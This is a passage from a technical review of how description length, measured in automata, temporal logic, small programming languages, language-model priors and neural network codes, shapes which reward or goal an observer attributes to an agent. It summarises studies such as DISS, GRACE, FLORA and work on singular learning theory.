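The size formula makes this difference larger. For an automaton with m states, s symbols, f accepting states and z transitions, it is

size = 3 + 2 log m + 2 log s + (f + 1) log m + z(log s + 2 log m).

The last term usually dominates. Encoding a transition means specifying a symbol and two states, and specifying a state takes more bits when there are more states. With four symbols, a transition takes 8.3 bits in a nine-state automaton and 5.2 bits in a three-state one. The transitions in the ordering example therefore take 100 bits in the single automaton and 21 in the conjunction. For a conjunction of n automata, Lauffer and colleagues add up the sizes and subtract (n − 1)(2 log s + 1), because they encode the number of symbols only once. They also subtract 2(n − 1) log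 m₁, where m₁ is the smallest automaton's number of states, because for each later automaton they encode only how many more states it has.

Lauffer and colleagues describe the result as a number of bits, but their formula uses natural logarithms, so it gives the length in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). This makes little difference to the search, because DISS also measures surprisal in nats and makes a task's probability proportional to e^−U. Both parts of the score therefore have the same unit, and only the constants 3 and 1 have a slightly different weight than they would in bits. Lengths given here in bits use base-2 logarithms.

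On the grid with lava and water, the search returned three automata. Their captions in the published version amount to "go to yellow", "avoid red" and "after blue, go to brown before yellow". Together they captured the task exactly, whereas the single automaton from the earlier paper allowed the agent to visit two of the colours in the wrong order. Both searches took about the same time and needed a similar number of labelled paths, fewer than 60 for the conjunction of the three automata.

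Counting states is a cruder way to compare conjunctions. Lauffer and colleagues use it inside the solver, where two automata with three states each are neither better nor worse than one with two states and one with four. In *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, Meng, An and colleagues (2025) proposed minimising the total number of states and breaking ties in favour of automata closer in size, which selects the two three-state automata. The size formula can reverse this choice. If every automaton has two transitions and one accepting state, the unequal pair takes 39.0 bits and the equal pair takes 39.2.

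Meng and colleagues don't fix the number of automata in advance. They also made the original search much faster by merging equivalent parts of the labelled examples. On 1,090 problems with four symbols and six automata, the older program solved 72 and theirs solved 1,089. Their tests used labelled examples, not demonstrations, so it remains unknown whether their criterion would attribute different goals to an agent. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the smallest reward machine is not necessarily the best for learning when an agent cannot observe its whole situation.

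### Did the language make the difference?

The comparison covers one task on one grid, and Lauffer and colleagues took the single automaton from the earlier paper instead of running the two languages side by side. Their method also takes the number of automata as an input, and the size formula has no separate term for it. Someone who already suspects that a task consists of three rules can therefore set that number to three without adding to the description length.

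The single automaton may have been wrong because the search stopped too early. In *L\*LM*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) used the same grid and task, but let a language model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, answer questions such as whether a given sequence of colours would be a success. Without these answers, the method is the original DISS, which never found an automaton that scored as well as the true one, so in those runs the true task had the best score and the search missed it. With the answers, the method often matched the true automaton's score, and many runs found exactly the right automaton. A single automaton can therefore express the task, and a search with this help can recover it.

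Other runs in the 2024 study ended with variants that could hardly be distinguished from the true task using the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reported the same in 2021. Many of the errors concerned what should happen after the agent visited a certain tile, which the layout and the 15-step horizon turned into a dead end. Some of the resulting sequences had exactly the same score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also gave the simpler example of a grid without lava, where no demonstration can show that the agent avoids lava.

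The one-time and standing rules for drying off predict the same demonstrations if the agent has no time to get wet and recharge again after its first recharge, so only their sizes can separate them. Applying the size formula to a compact description of each gives these lengths in bits:

| Language | One-time rule | Standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| single automaton | 57.0 | 91.7 |
| conjunction | 47.0 | 46.4 |

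In the single automaton, the standing rule needs a second copy of the wet state and its transitions for the time after the first recharge. The conjunction needs only one copy, because a separate automaton tracks whether the agent has recharged. The one-time rule is harder to split, since whether the drying rule still applies depends on whether the agent has recharged. Its shortest conjunction here combines a two-state automaton for lava with a four-state one for everything else.

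An observer who uses single automata initially considers the one-time rule about 28 billion times as probable as the standing rule, while one who uses conjunctions considers the standing rule about one and a half times as probable as the one-time rule. If the true rule is the standing one, the first observer will wrongly expect a wet robot to recharge on a later visit without drying off. A change of language is therefore enough to produce an error of this kind, though the published error may have arisen in a different way.

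### Temporal logic

Temporal logic offers a third way to describe the task. Linear temporal logic on finite sequences, or LTLf, combines statements about the current tile with operators such as "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). The standing rule becomes

F yellow ∧ ¬F(red ∨ (blue ∧ (¬brown U yellow))).

The first part requires a visit to yellow. The second forbids red, and also forbids any blue that leads to yellow without brown in between. The one-time rule becomes

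¬F red ∧ ((blue → (¬yellow U brown)) U yellow),

which means that until the first yellow, every blue must have a brown after it before any yellow.

These formulas need no brackets or end mark if each operator is written before its arguments. The four colours and six operators make ten symbols, so each symbol takes 3.3 bits. The one-time rule takes 12 symbols, or 39.9 bits, and the standing rule takes 13, or 43.2 bits. The one-time rule is again shorter, but by only 3.3 bits instead of nearly 35.

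For other tasks the differences can be much larger. Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024) summarise the known succinctness gaps in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*. The smallest automaton for an LTLf formula of length n can be double-exponential in n, with a size on the order of 2^(2^n). For pure-past logic, whose operators refer to earlier steps in the sequence instead of later ones, the smallest automaton is at most single-exponential.

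The difference arises because an automaton reads from the past towards the future. For a formula about the past, it can keep one bit for each part of the formula and update the bits with every new symbol, so a formula with n parts needs at most 2^n states. For a formula about the future, the truth of each part can depend on symbols the automaton has not yet read. A deterministic automaton therefore has to track the set of combinations of truth values that are still possible, and there can be 2^(2^n) such sets.

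A goal about the past can have a short formula but require a large automaton. The formula for "the tenth tile from the end was blue" needs only nine copies of the operator "yesterday" and the word "blue". Since any tile might be the tenth from the end, the automaton's state must record whether each of the last ten tiles was blue, which takes 1,024 states.

LTLf and pure-past logic can express exactly the same goals, but in the worst case, translating a goal in either direction makes its description at least exponentially longer. An observer who has chosen temporal logic therefore still has to choose between operators that refer to the future and operators that refer to the past.

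Automata can also give the shorter description. An automaton with two states can represent "visit water an even number of times", but no formula in linear temporal logic can. Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert (2022), in *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic*, explain that the logic can express only what counter-free automata can represent. An automaton is counter-free if any sequence that returns it to a state after several repetitions also returns it to that state after one. The two-state automaton violates this condition because it returns to its starting state after two visits to water but not after one.

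Boker and colleagues proved exactly how much longer a description can become when an automaton is translated into a formula, for sequences that contain only one symbol and so differ only in length. The description grows by at most a constant factor if the automaton is deterministic. It can grow quadratically if the automaton is nondeterministic, meaning that it may have several transitions for one symbol and accepts if any of them leads to success. It can grow exponentially if the automaton is alternating, meaning that it can also require several runs to succeed at once.

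The quadratic gap arises from goals such as requiring the number of visits to be a sum of tens and elevens. A nondeterministic automaton can branch after each group to read either ten or eleven more visits, so its size grows in proportion to the size of the groups. Every number above 89 is such a sum, but 89 is not. A formula whose temporal operators are nested n deep cannot distinguish two lengths greater than n, so this goal needs a formula at least 89 levels deep.

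With more than one symbol, the exact gap is less clear. For finite sequences, the known translation from counter-free automata produces formulas of at most double-exponential length. For infinite sequences, Boker and colleagues gave a translation that can produce formulas of triple-exponential length. These are upper bounds, so shorter formulas may exist.

### The example grid as an automaton

An automaton must track the agent's position to describe the four rewards of the running example. Suppose the agent starts in the top left corner, the automaton reads its presses of up, down, left and right, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state.

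| Reward | States | Transitions | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| right column | 8 | 14 | 131 |
| corner | 64 | 224 | 3,167 |
| scattered eight | 64 | 224 | 3,209 |
| chessboard | 64 | 224 | 3,353 |

"Right column" needs only eight states because it depends only on the horizontal coordinate. The other three rewards need a state for every cell. From any two starting cells, the same sequence of moves against the walls can bring an agent to neighboring cells, and further moves can shift that pair anywhere on the grid. Two cells can therefore share a state only if the rewarded cells form whole rows or whole columns. The descriptions of these three rewards have similar lengths because nearly all of each one is a map of the grid.

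"Corner" takes 3,167 bits as a single automaton but only 251 as a conjunction of two eight-state automata, one checking that the agent is in the right column and the other that it is in the top row. "Right column" is shorter in both languages, but each press in the corner saves 0.58 bits under "corner". "Corner" would therefore have the lower score only after more than 5,000 presses in the corner with single automata, or a little over 200 with conjunctions.

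All of these lengths depend on what the automaton reads. If the rewarded cells have their own colour and the automaton reads colours instead of presses, two states and two transitions describe any of the four rewards in 15 bits. On the grid with lava and water, the tile colours likewise mark where the water is without adding to the description length.

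## Programs in small languages and code written by language models

A small programming language can describe "corner" without the map of the grid that an automaton needed, because the language supplies the coordinates x and y as primitives. If every program halts, a computer can find the shortest description of a reward by trying the programs in order of length.

### Counting symbols

The simplest way to measure a program's length is to count its symbols. For the running example, suppose the language has 16 symbols, so that each takes 4 bits: `and`, `or`, `not`, `=`, `+`, `mod` (the remainder after division), `x`, `y` and the digits 1 to 8. As in the temporal formulas, operators come before their arguments, so `= x 8` means that x equals 8, and expressions need no brackets or end mark.

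| Reward | Expression | Symbols | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| right column | `= x 8` | 3 | 12 |
| corner | `and = x 8 = y 8` | 7 | 28 |
| chessboard | `= mod x 2 mod y 2` | 7 | 28 |
| scattered eight | eight terms like the one for "corner", joined by seven `or`s | 63 | 252 |

The first three expressions are the shortest possible. The length of the last is only an upper bound, and a poor one, because the list code takes 38.1 bits for the same reward. Using a first bit to mark each description as a list or an expression would limit "scattered eight" to 39.1 bits and add 1 bit to each of the others.

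Another common measure is the size of the syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program nest inside one another. In this language the tree has one node per symbol, so ranking programs by tree size gives the same order as ranking them by symbol count. Ranking them by tree depth gives a different order, and depth can vary much less than symbol count. "Scattered eight" has nine times as many symbols as "corner" but only six levels, compared with three for "corner".

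In this language, one corner of the grid takes more bits to describe than the other three. The bottom right corner, (8,1), is the only cell where x equals y + 7, so `= x + y 7` describes it in 20 bits. The top left corner also takes 20 bits, as does the bottom left, the only cell where x + y equals 2. The matching expression for the top right corner would need the number 16, but the language has no number above 8. "Corner" therefore takes 8 bits more than its mirror images and has 1/256 of the prior probability of each. If the designer had numbered the cells from the top right, the bottom left corner would need the extra 8 bits instead.

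A reward missing from the list causes a more serious problem. The expression `= x y` takes only 12 bits and rewards the agent on the diagonal from (1,1) to (8,8). Suppose again that the agent chooses at random among equally good actions. Every cell on the diagonal is seven moves from the top left, so right and down are equally good and each of the agent's seven moves takes 1 bit to record. Once the agent is in the corner, the diagonal reward predicts the same presses as "corner". After n presses there, the scores are 28 + n for "corner", 12 + 1.58n for "right column" and 19 + n for the diagonal.

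"Right column" has the lowest score at first, but from the twelfth press on, the diagonal has the lowest score of any reward in the language. It stays 9 bits below "corner" however long the agent remains there. An observer would then expect an agent placed at (1,1) to stay put, but an agent that wanted the top right corner would make 14 moves to reach it. This mistake could not happen in the list code, where the diagonal takes 38.1 bits and "corner" takes 12.0.

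### Grammars and new primitives

Four bits per symbol is wasteful, because many strings of symbols are not valid programs. A grammar removes some of the waste by giving probabilities only to the symbols that can come next. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, each kind of gap in a program has its own set of options, and the program's probability is the product of the probabilities of the choices made. The description length is the surprisal of the program under the grammar.

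In the 16-symbol language, a slot for a condition can hold `and`, `or`, `not` or `=`, and a slot for a number can hold any of the other twelve symbols. If the options for each slot are equally likely, choosing a symbol takes 2 bits for a condition and 3.58 bits for a number. Half of the probability goes to expressions that never end, because three of the four options for a condition require at least one more condition. Excluding these expressions would shorten every description by 1 bit, leaving the differences in length between descriptions unchanged.

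The next table compares the two codes. Its last column again uses symbols of equal length but adds a seventeenth, `both`, so `both 8` means x and y are both 8. Each symbol then takes 4.09 bits.

| Reward | 16 equal symbols | Grammar | 17 equal symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| right column | 12 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| diagonal | 12 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| bottom right corner | 20 | 16.3 | 20.4 |
| corner | 28 | 20.3 | 8.2 |
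| chessboard | 28 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
| scattered eight | 252 | 176.7 | 257.5 |

The grammar breaks the tie between "corner" and "chessboard", because conditions now take fewer bits than arithmetic. The new primitive has a much larger effect. It makes "corner" the shortest of the six and gives it the lowest score from the start, so the observer no longer attributes the diagonal to the agent.

A grammar's probabilities can also be estimated from earlier goals. If a quarter of the numbers in those goals were 8, and the other options stayed equally likely, "corner" would take 17.7 bits and "chessboard" 25.2. The code then reflects both which goals people tend to have and what the language can express.

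Both codes measure only the shortest expression for a reward, but most rewards have several expressions. Any two of the conditions x = 8, y = 8 and x = y are enough to define "corner", and the order doesn't matter, so at least 24 seven-symbol expressions denote it. Adding up their probabilities shortens the description of "corner" by at least 4.6 bits. "Right column" has only two three-symbol expressions, so its description gets about 1 bit shorter. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) computes both kinds of measure for a language with five instructions and a halt symbol. It runs every program up to a length limit and records, for each output, the shortest description and the total weight of the programs that produce it.

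### A language made from people's games

The choice of primitives is less arbitrary if it comes from goals that people actually have. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked participants to explore a simulated child's bedroom and invent a single-player game with a scoring rule. After exclusions, 98 games remained. The researchers translated each one into code by hand, starting from the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems, and extending it when a game contained something it could not express.

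Every program in the resulting language has a section of "preferences", which describe what the player has to do, and a section of scoring rules. Setup instructions and conditions for ending the game are optional. A preference can have several phases. In a preference for throwing a ball into a bin, for example, the player first holds the ball, then the ball moves while nobody holds it, and finally it lies still in the bin. An interpreter turns the program into a state machine, which computes a score from a recording of play.

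The recordings offer a partial check on the translations. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one part of their own program, and 56 satisfied every part. The others may have failed at their game or not tried it, so their recordings do not show that the translations were wrong.

People reused the same building blocks often enough that a code fitted to their frequencies would save many bits. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures, ignoring which objects they involved. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while 63 appeared only once. These figures imply about 525 occurrences in total. The fitted code would use about 3 bits for the most common structure, which occurred 62 times, and about 9 bits for each structure that appeared once. A code that treated all 126 structures alike would use 7 bits for each.

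Davidson and colleagues scored programs with a fitness function, a weighted sum of 89 program features, rather than by code length. To learn the weights, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each human game by deleting a random part and regrowing it from the grammar, then trained the function to rate the original above the copies. The features include the size and depth of the syntax tree, so the function measured length, but the researchers set no penalty for it in advance.

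The feature with the largest weight was an average score from a 5-gram model, which predicts each symbol from the four before it. Because the score is averaged over symbols, a program twice as long can score just as well, even though its total surprisal would be about twice as large. Even so, the fittest programs were simple throwing games. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this is because longer programs have more places where errors can occur and because throwing games were common among the 98 games.

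They also tried sampling from the grammar alone, after fitting its probabilities to the human games. This baseline, the closest to a description length, did much worse than the full model. The grammar allows a bin inside a ball as readily as a ball inside a bin, and both take the same number of symbols, so counting symbols cannot distinguish them. Two other features check whether anyone in the recordings had ever satisfied a condition. With these features, 75.75% of the generated games had only parts that someone had satisfied, compared with 29.20% without them.

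To generate new games, an evolutionary search kept the fittest program for each of 2,000 combinations of properties, such as the number of ball-throwing preferences. A hundred people rated 30 human games, 30 generated games with the same combinations of properties ("matched") and 30 with combinations that no human game had ("unmatched"). They read plain-English versions that GPT-4 had helped write from the programs. The average ratings for how human-like the games seemed, on a five-point scale, were 2.81 for human games, 2.67 for matched games and 2.12 for unmatched ones. Human and matched games did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any of the seven questions that people answered about each game.

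Games with higher fitness tended to be rated as more understandable, more fun to play and more human-like, but less creative. The raters often disagreed, and Davidson and colleagues had dropped the ten unmatched games with the lowest fitness. Still, the results suggest that the fitness function captures something about which goals people find natural. Davidson and colleagues propose using goal programs as a prior for inferring what other people want, which would require turning fitness into probabilities that add up to 1.

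### Rewards written from demonstrations

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write reward functions in Python from recordings of an expert and of an agent acting at random. An evolutionary search then improves these functions. In each round, the model receives an existing function, along with states that the function scored badly, and writes a new version. The search keeps the functions that best separate the expert's states from the others, regardless of program length. Sapora and colleagues say that the symbolic form acts as an implicit regulariser, which discourages overfitting, but they do not measure this.

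On BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks with written instructions, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough for the rewards to separate the test states perfectly. Agents trained on a single reward function covering all the tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward.

Many candidate programs can achieve perfect separation, and the search does not favor short ones. But a length penalty would not always help. In a task that required opening two doors in a particular order, the method often produced a reward that ignored the order. That reward is simpler than the correct one, so a length penalty would have made the mistake more likely. Sapora and colleagues note that adding a recording of the doors being opened in the wrong order corrects the mistake.

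Their programs also show that much of a reward's length can be unrelated to the goal. One reward for setting a timer on an Android phone is about 220 lines long, and most of those lines read the requested time from the instruction and find the current digits in a description of the screen. If the phone supplied both numbers as primitives, a single comparison could express success. On BabyAI, the method gradually built such primitives itself. After the tenth generation it created few new functions and mostly reused existing ones, which spreads the length of their definitions over many tasks.

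FLORA, which Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) present in *Beyond Pixels*, splits the search in two. GPT-4.1 proposes the structure of a program, and Bayesian optimisation, a method for tuning numbers with few trials, sets its thresholds and weights. The input is the movement of tracked points on the robot's gripper and the objects, taken from five demonstrations of a task. The objective has three parts:

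- how often the program identifies the current stage of the task correctly;
- how steadily its output rises during a demonstration;
- how often the resulting reward for a step is not negative.

None of these involves length, and the tuned numbers are not penalized for precision. Xu and colleagues instead guard against overfitting by tuning the numbers on 60% of the demonstrations and using the other 40% to help choose among structures.

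To test the symbolic form, Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same input and objective. The network tracked progress through successful attempts slightly better, with a correlation of 0.99 compared with 0.97 for the program. But it was worse at ranking successful, partly successful and random attempts, with a correlation of 0.60 compared with 0.80. When the objects started in new positions, the ranking correlations were much closer, at 0.57 for the program and 0.52 for the network. The comparison supports using programs for this purpose, but it does not show that shorter programs generalise better, because it did not include programs of different lengths.

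The length of a FLORA program would be a poor measure of the complexity of the robot's goal, because the task's own success signal defines the goal and the program only supplies a form of potential shaping. Two programs of very different lengths can therefore guide a robot towards the same goal.

*Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces* (Memery and Subr, 2026) penalises only the length of primitives, which are detectors for events in a physics simulation, such as a ball rebounding from a cushion. Language models write these detectors. A detector with n lines has ln(n)/5 subtracted from its fitness, so going from 10 lines to 100 raises the penalty only from 0.46 to 0.92, while a description length would grow roughly tenfold. A model then combines the detectors into reward programs, which have no length penalty.

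In one of their examples, the request is to pot the 9-ball in the lower left pocket without touching a cushion. The reward program also requires the cue ball to curve around the black ball and finish near a particular spot, neither of which was in the request. The prompt had encouraged the model to build up the reward step by step to make it easier to optimise, so the extra length describes a way of reaching the goal.

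There is some evidence that shorter programs predict behaviour better, even when the method doesn't favour short ones. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) infers programs that reproduce an agent's behaviour, and in two environments the predictions were more accurate when the programs were shorter, measured in characters. But the number of programs generated varied along with their average length, so length may not be the cause. The programs are also policies, not reward functions.

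### A language model's probability as a code length

A language model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. A program's description length under the model is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, including that of the final end marker. For example, a five-token program with token probabilities of 1/16, 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1 takes 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 8 bits. This code covers every string of tokens, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can compute a program's length.

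Under a language model, a long program that resembles many others in the training data can take fewer bits than a short, unusual one. This could remove accidental differences such as the extra 8 bits for the top right corner, since people mention that corner as easily as the others. It also introduces new ones, because a goal that people often write about gets a shorter description than an equally simple goal that they rarely mention.

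Variable names, comments and layout also add bits without affecting the reward. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out that a model's probabilities apply to implementations, so two programs that compute the same function can have different probabilities. The function's length should come from the total probability of all the programs that compute it. No one can list all of those programs, so the method samples programs from the model, weights them and adds up the weights of those that behave alike. A rare function may not appear in the sample.

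The description length a language model assigns to a program also depends on the prompt. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* uses the model's distribution before it receives any examples as the prior. But in GRACE, the model receives the demonstrations before it writes a reward, so its probabilities already reflect them. Computing description lengths from these probabilities and then adding the surprisal of the same demonstrations would count the demonstrations twice.

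The invariance theorem gives no useful guarantee here, because a Python program that decodes this code has to contain the language model. Qwen3-Coder-30B, one of the models that Sapora and colleagues used, has about 30 billion parameters, which take 480 billion bits at 16 bits each. With a constant that large, the theorem allows two language models to rank the same two rewards in opposite orders of simplicity.

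A principle in plain English, such as "go to the top right corner", can also serve as the description, with the surprisal of the sentence as its length. But a sentence specifies a reward function only once it is interpreted, so the representation language needs a rule for interpreting it. If another language model interprets the sentence, that model becomes part of the decoder, but the description length does not include it. Some principles also have no obvious single reading. Davidson and colleagues give the example of wanting to do well in school, and suggest that such a goal may correspond to a distribution over programs.

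Vagueness adds little to the score. Suppose "go to the right-hand end" has two equally likely readings, "corner" and "right column". The probability of the agent's behaviour under the sentence is the average of its probabilities under the two readings. That average is at least half the larger probability, so the surprisal is at most 1 bit more than under the better reading. If the more precise sentence takes 5 extra bits to write, the vague one always has the lower score, however much behaviour is observed. The observer can still learn from the behaviour which reading is right, but only by keeping track of the readings separately.

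## Neural reward models

A neural network can also represent a reward function, with its weights as the description. The smallest case is a single threshold unit, which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. On the example grid, the unit pays 1 wherever

ax + by + c > 0.

With a = b = 1 and c = −15, it denotes "corner", because only the top right cell has x + y above 15. With a = 1, b = 0 and c = −7, it denotes "right column". Each description has three numbers, so at 16 bits per number each reward takes 48 bits.

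A single unit can't represent "chessboard". Among the four cells at the bottom left, (1,1) and (2,2) have a reward and (1,2) and (2,1) don't. The unit's total would have to be positive for each of the first two cells and zero or negative for each of the other two. But the totals for each pair add up to 3a + 3b + 2c, and this sum can't be positive for one pair and zero or negative for the other.

Adding a layer of hidden units solves the problem. Fourteen hidden units can test whether x + y is above 2, above 3 and so on up to 15. The output starts at 1 and alternately subtracts and adds 1 for each unit that switches on. Each hidden unit has three numbers and the output has 15, which makes 57 numbers, or 912 bits. Fewer hidden units may be enough, but a single layer needs at least seven, because the reward changes seven times along every row and each unit can switch only once along a row.

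"Chessboard" has a long description only because of the kind of unit used. If a unit outputs 1 whenever the cosine of its total is positive, a = b = π and c = 0 give "chessboard" in 48 bits. With small weights, the same unit behaves like a threshold, so "corner" and "right column" still take 48 bits. The function a unit applies to its total is therefore a primitive of the representation language.

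An observer usually fixes the architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of units, before fitting a reward. Sixteen hidden units can express all four rewards of the running example, including "scattered eight", which needs two units per cell. Each reward then takes 65 numbers, or 1,040 bits, to describe, so description length no longer distinguishes between them, as with fixed-format tables.

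Parameter counts are also far too high as estimates of how much a network has learned. Blier and Ollivier (2018) note in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that a million parameters at 32 bits each take 32 million bits. That is about 200 times as many as it takes to write out, without any model, the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes.

### Shorter codes for weights

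Quantisation rounds each of a network's n weights to one of q levels, so the description takes n log₂ q bits. Pruning removes the weights that matter least, and the code for weighted features then gives the description length of the remaining weights.

Both codes describe one setting of the weights, but many settings produce the same reward. For example, reordering the fourteen hidden units for "chessboard" changes nothing, and 14! orders are possible, so adding up their probabilities saves at least 36 bits. A measure that counts every setting is the surprisal of getting the reward from random weights:

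L(R) = −log₂ P(a network with random weights computes R).

The next table shows these measures for a single threshold unit. The quantised code uses the smallest nearly symmetric range of whole numbers that works, which is −8 to 7 for "right column" and −16 to 15 for "corner". The random weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero.

| Measure | Right column | Corner (top right) | Bottom left corner |
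|---|---|---|---|
| three 16-bit numbers | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| pruned | 35.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| quantised | 12 | 15 | 9 |
| random weights | 15.2 | 14.6 | 7.1 |

With pruning, "right column" is 14 bits shorter than "corner" because one of its weights is zero. With random weights, "corner" is slightly shorter, and the bottom left corner is about 180 times as probable as the top right one. This is because coordinates run from 1 to 8, so the unit needs a large offset relative to its weights to pick out the top right corner. If the coordinates were centred on the middle of the grid, the two corners would have equal description lengths.

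### Variational and prequential codes

A variational code saves bits by leaving the weights imprecise. The sender and the receiver agree on a prior distribution α over the weights, and the sender chooses a second distribution β that fits the data. The length is

KL(β‖α) + the average surprisal of the data for weights drawn from β.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence here gives the description length of the weights. A weight with no effect on the data can keep its prior distribution and takes 0 bits. If a weight's prior is a normal distribution centered on zero, and β narrows it to a sixteenth of its width without moving the center, the weight takes 3.3 bits.

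A prequential code never describes the weights at all. Both parties start with the same untrained network and the same training algorithm. The sender encodes each label using the network's current prediction, and both then train their copies on that label. The length is the sum of the surprisals along the way:

L = Σ −log₂ P(next label | network trained on the labels so far).

The list code for rewarded cells is a code of this kind. Suppose a learner goes through the 64 cells and, after seeing n cells of which k were rewarded, assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next one being rewarded. Whatever order the cells come in, the surprisals add up to exactly the list lengths, 12.0 bits for "corner" and 38.1 for "right column". This learner ignores where the cells are. A network with x and y as inputs might learn after a few cells that the whole column is rewarded, and the later cells would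 then take fewer bits.

Blier and Ollivier compared such codes on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. These are the lengths in thousands of bits:

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| labels without a model | 199 | 166 |
| 32-bit weights | > 8,600 | > 428,000 |
| compressed weights | > 400 | > 14,000 |
| weights in a random subspace | > 9.28 | > 92.8 |
| variational | 22–24 | 89.0 |
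| prequential | 4.10 | 45.3 |

The rows marked ">" count only the weights, while the variational and prequential rows include the labels. The subspace code restricts training to a few random directions, 290 for MNIST, and describes only the position along them. Its networks were less accurate than most of the others. The networks differ between rows because Blier and Ollivier reported the best-compressing network for the variational and prequential codes and took the other figures from earlier work. Even so, the choice of code changes the length by a factor of about 2,000 on MNIST and more than 9,000 on CIFAR-10.

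The weak variational result surprised Blier and Ollivier, since variational training minimises exactly this description length. They suggest that the optimisation may be imperfect or that independent normal distributions may fit the weights badly, but they leave the question open. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* describes a variational code with an adaptive prior, in which the sender first transmits the prior's parameters. An adaptive prior might not help much here, because Blier and Ollivier tried several priors and got similar results.

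With a prequential code, a large network may predict worse than chance while it has few examples, and the bits lost then stay in the total. One network on CIFAR-10 beat random guessing on new labels after 1,000 examples, but its total code length didn't fall below that of random guessing until 5,000. An observer with a short record of an agent's behaviour may never have enough examples to make up for the early losses.

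### The network's share of the code

A prequential length covers both the labels and the network. Blier and Ollivier isolate the network's share by subtracting the surprisal of the same labels under the final network. Suppose a network encodes four labels at 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 bits while it learns, and at 0.1 bits each once it is trained. The whole code takes 2.4 bits and the labels account for 0.4, which leaves 2.0 bits for the network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes a simple model in this sense as one that is learned quickly.

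The subtraction is only a heuristic, because the code consists entirely of encoded labels and contains no weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that both terms are upper bounds on the ideal lengths, so their difference is not itself an upper bound. It also cautions that even if a program of the estimated length exists, it may take much longer to run than the training did.

The same paper also uses requential coding, which does describe the network explicitly. A student network trains on artificial data drawn from a teacher network, and encoding each step takes about as many bits as the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. Prequential estimates were typically several times larger than requential ones, though the two methods usually ranked datasets similarly. Requential coding is two to ten times slower.

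In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) strengthened the case for the subtraction for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. They proved that, on average, the network's share is at least the description length of the trained weights in a code that favours the weights the training algorithm tends to produce. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the network's share also had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the gap between training and test error.

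In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) subtract the final network's loss on new examples from the prequential code length, whereas Blier and Ollivier subtract its loss on the training labels. The two measures differ most for memorised noise. If a network memorises 1,000 coin flips, the prequential code takes about 1,000 bits. The final network predicts the training labels perfectly, so Blier and Ollivier's measure is also about 1,000 bits. On new flips the network does no better than chance, so the excess description length is about zero. The two measures would therefore differ greatly for a reward like "scattered eight", which a network can only memorise.

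Either result depends on the training algorithm and the order of the examples. These are part of the language, as are the architecture and the initial weights, so the description length does not include them. Goal attribution poses a further difficulty, because an observer who trains a reward network on an agent's actions gets a prequential code length only for the reward that training arrives at. To compare "corner" with "right column", the observer would have to train a separate network on the values of each.

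### Singular learning theory

Quantisation works because many changes to a network's weights hardly affect its output. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, uses the local learning coefficient, λ, to measure this freedom. As ε shrinks, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of a minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2. If one of two parameters has no effect, λ falls from 1 to 1/2.

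Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this coefficient into a description length. Their two-part code gives shorter descriptions to predictions that a larger volume of weights can produce, much like the random-weight measure for a threshold unit. With n examples, the tolerance ε can be about 1/n, since the data cannot justify greater precision. If the network can match the process that generated the data, the code exceeds the ideal length by about λ log n, minus a smaller term. For quantised weights, a less formal version of the argument gives

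bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

The whole network therefore takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, and halving the permitted loss adds λ bits, however many weights there are.

Unlike the fixed length L(R) in a two-part score, this length grows with the number of examples. If two networks fit equally well but their coefficients differ by 1, their lengths differ by about 10 bits after 1,000 examples and 20 bits after a million. An observer who measures network complexity this way therefore becomes more confident in the simpler explanation as data accumulate, even if both continue to fit equally well.

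Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each stage of training, they looked for the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98), though they left some stages out of the fits. Nobody knows the true coefficients of such large models, and the estimates are sensitive to the method's settings.

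Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to agents. They trained networks to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 by 11 grid, where the cheese was often in the top left corner. Training typically passed through three stages:

| Behaviour | Average estimate of λ |
|---|---|
| moves up or left at random | 28 |
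| heads for the top left, collecting cheese on the way if possible | 126 |
| goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

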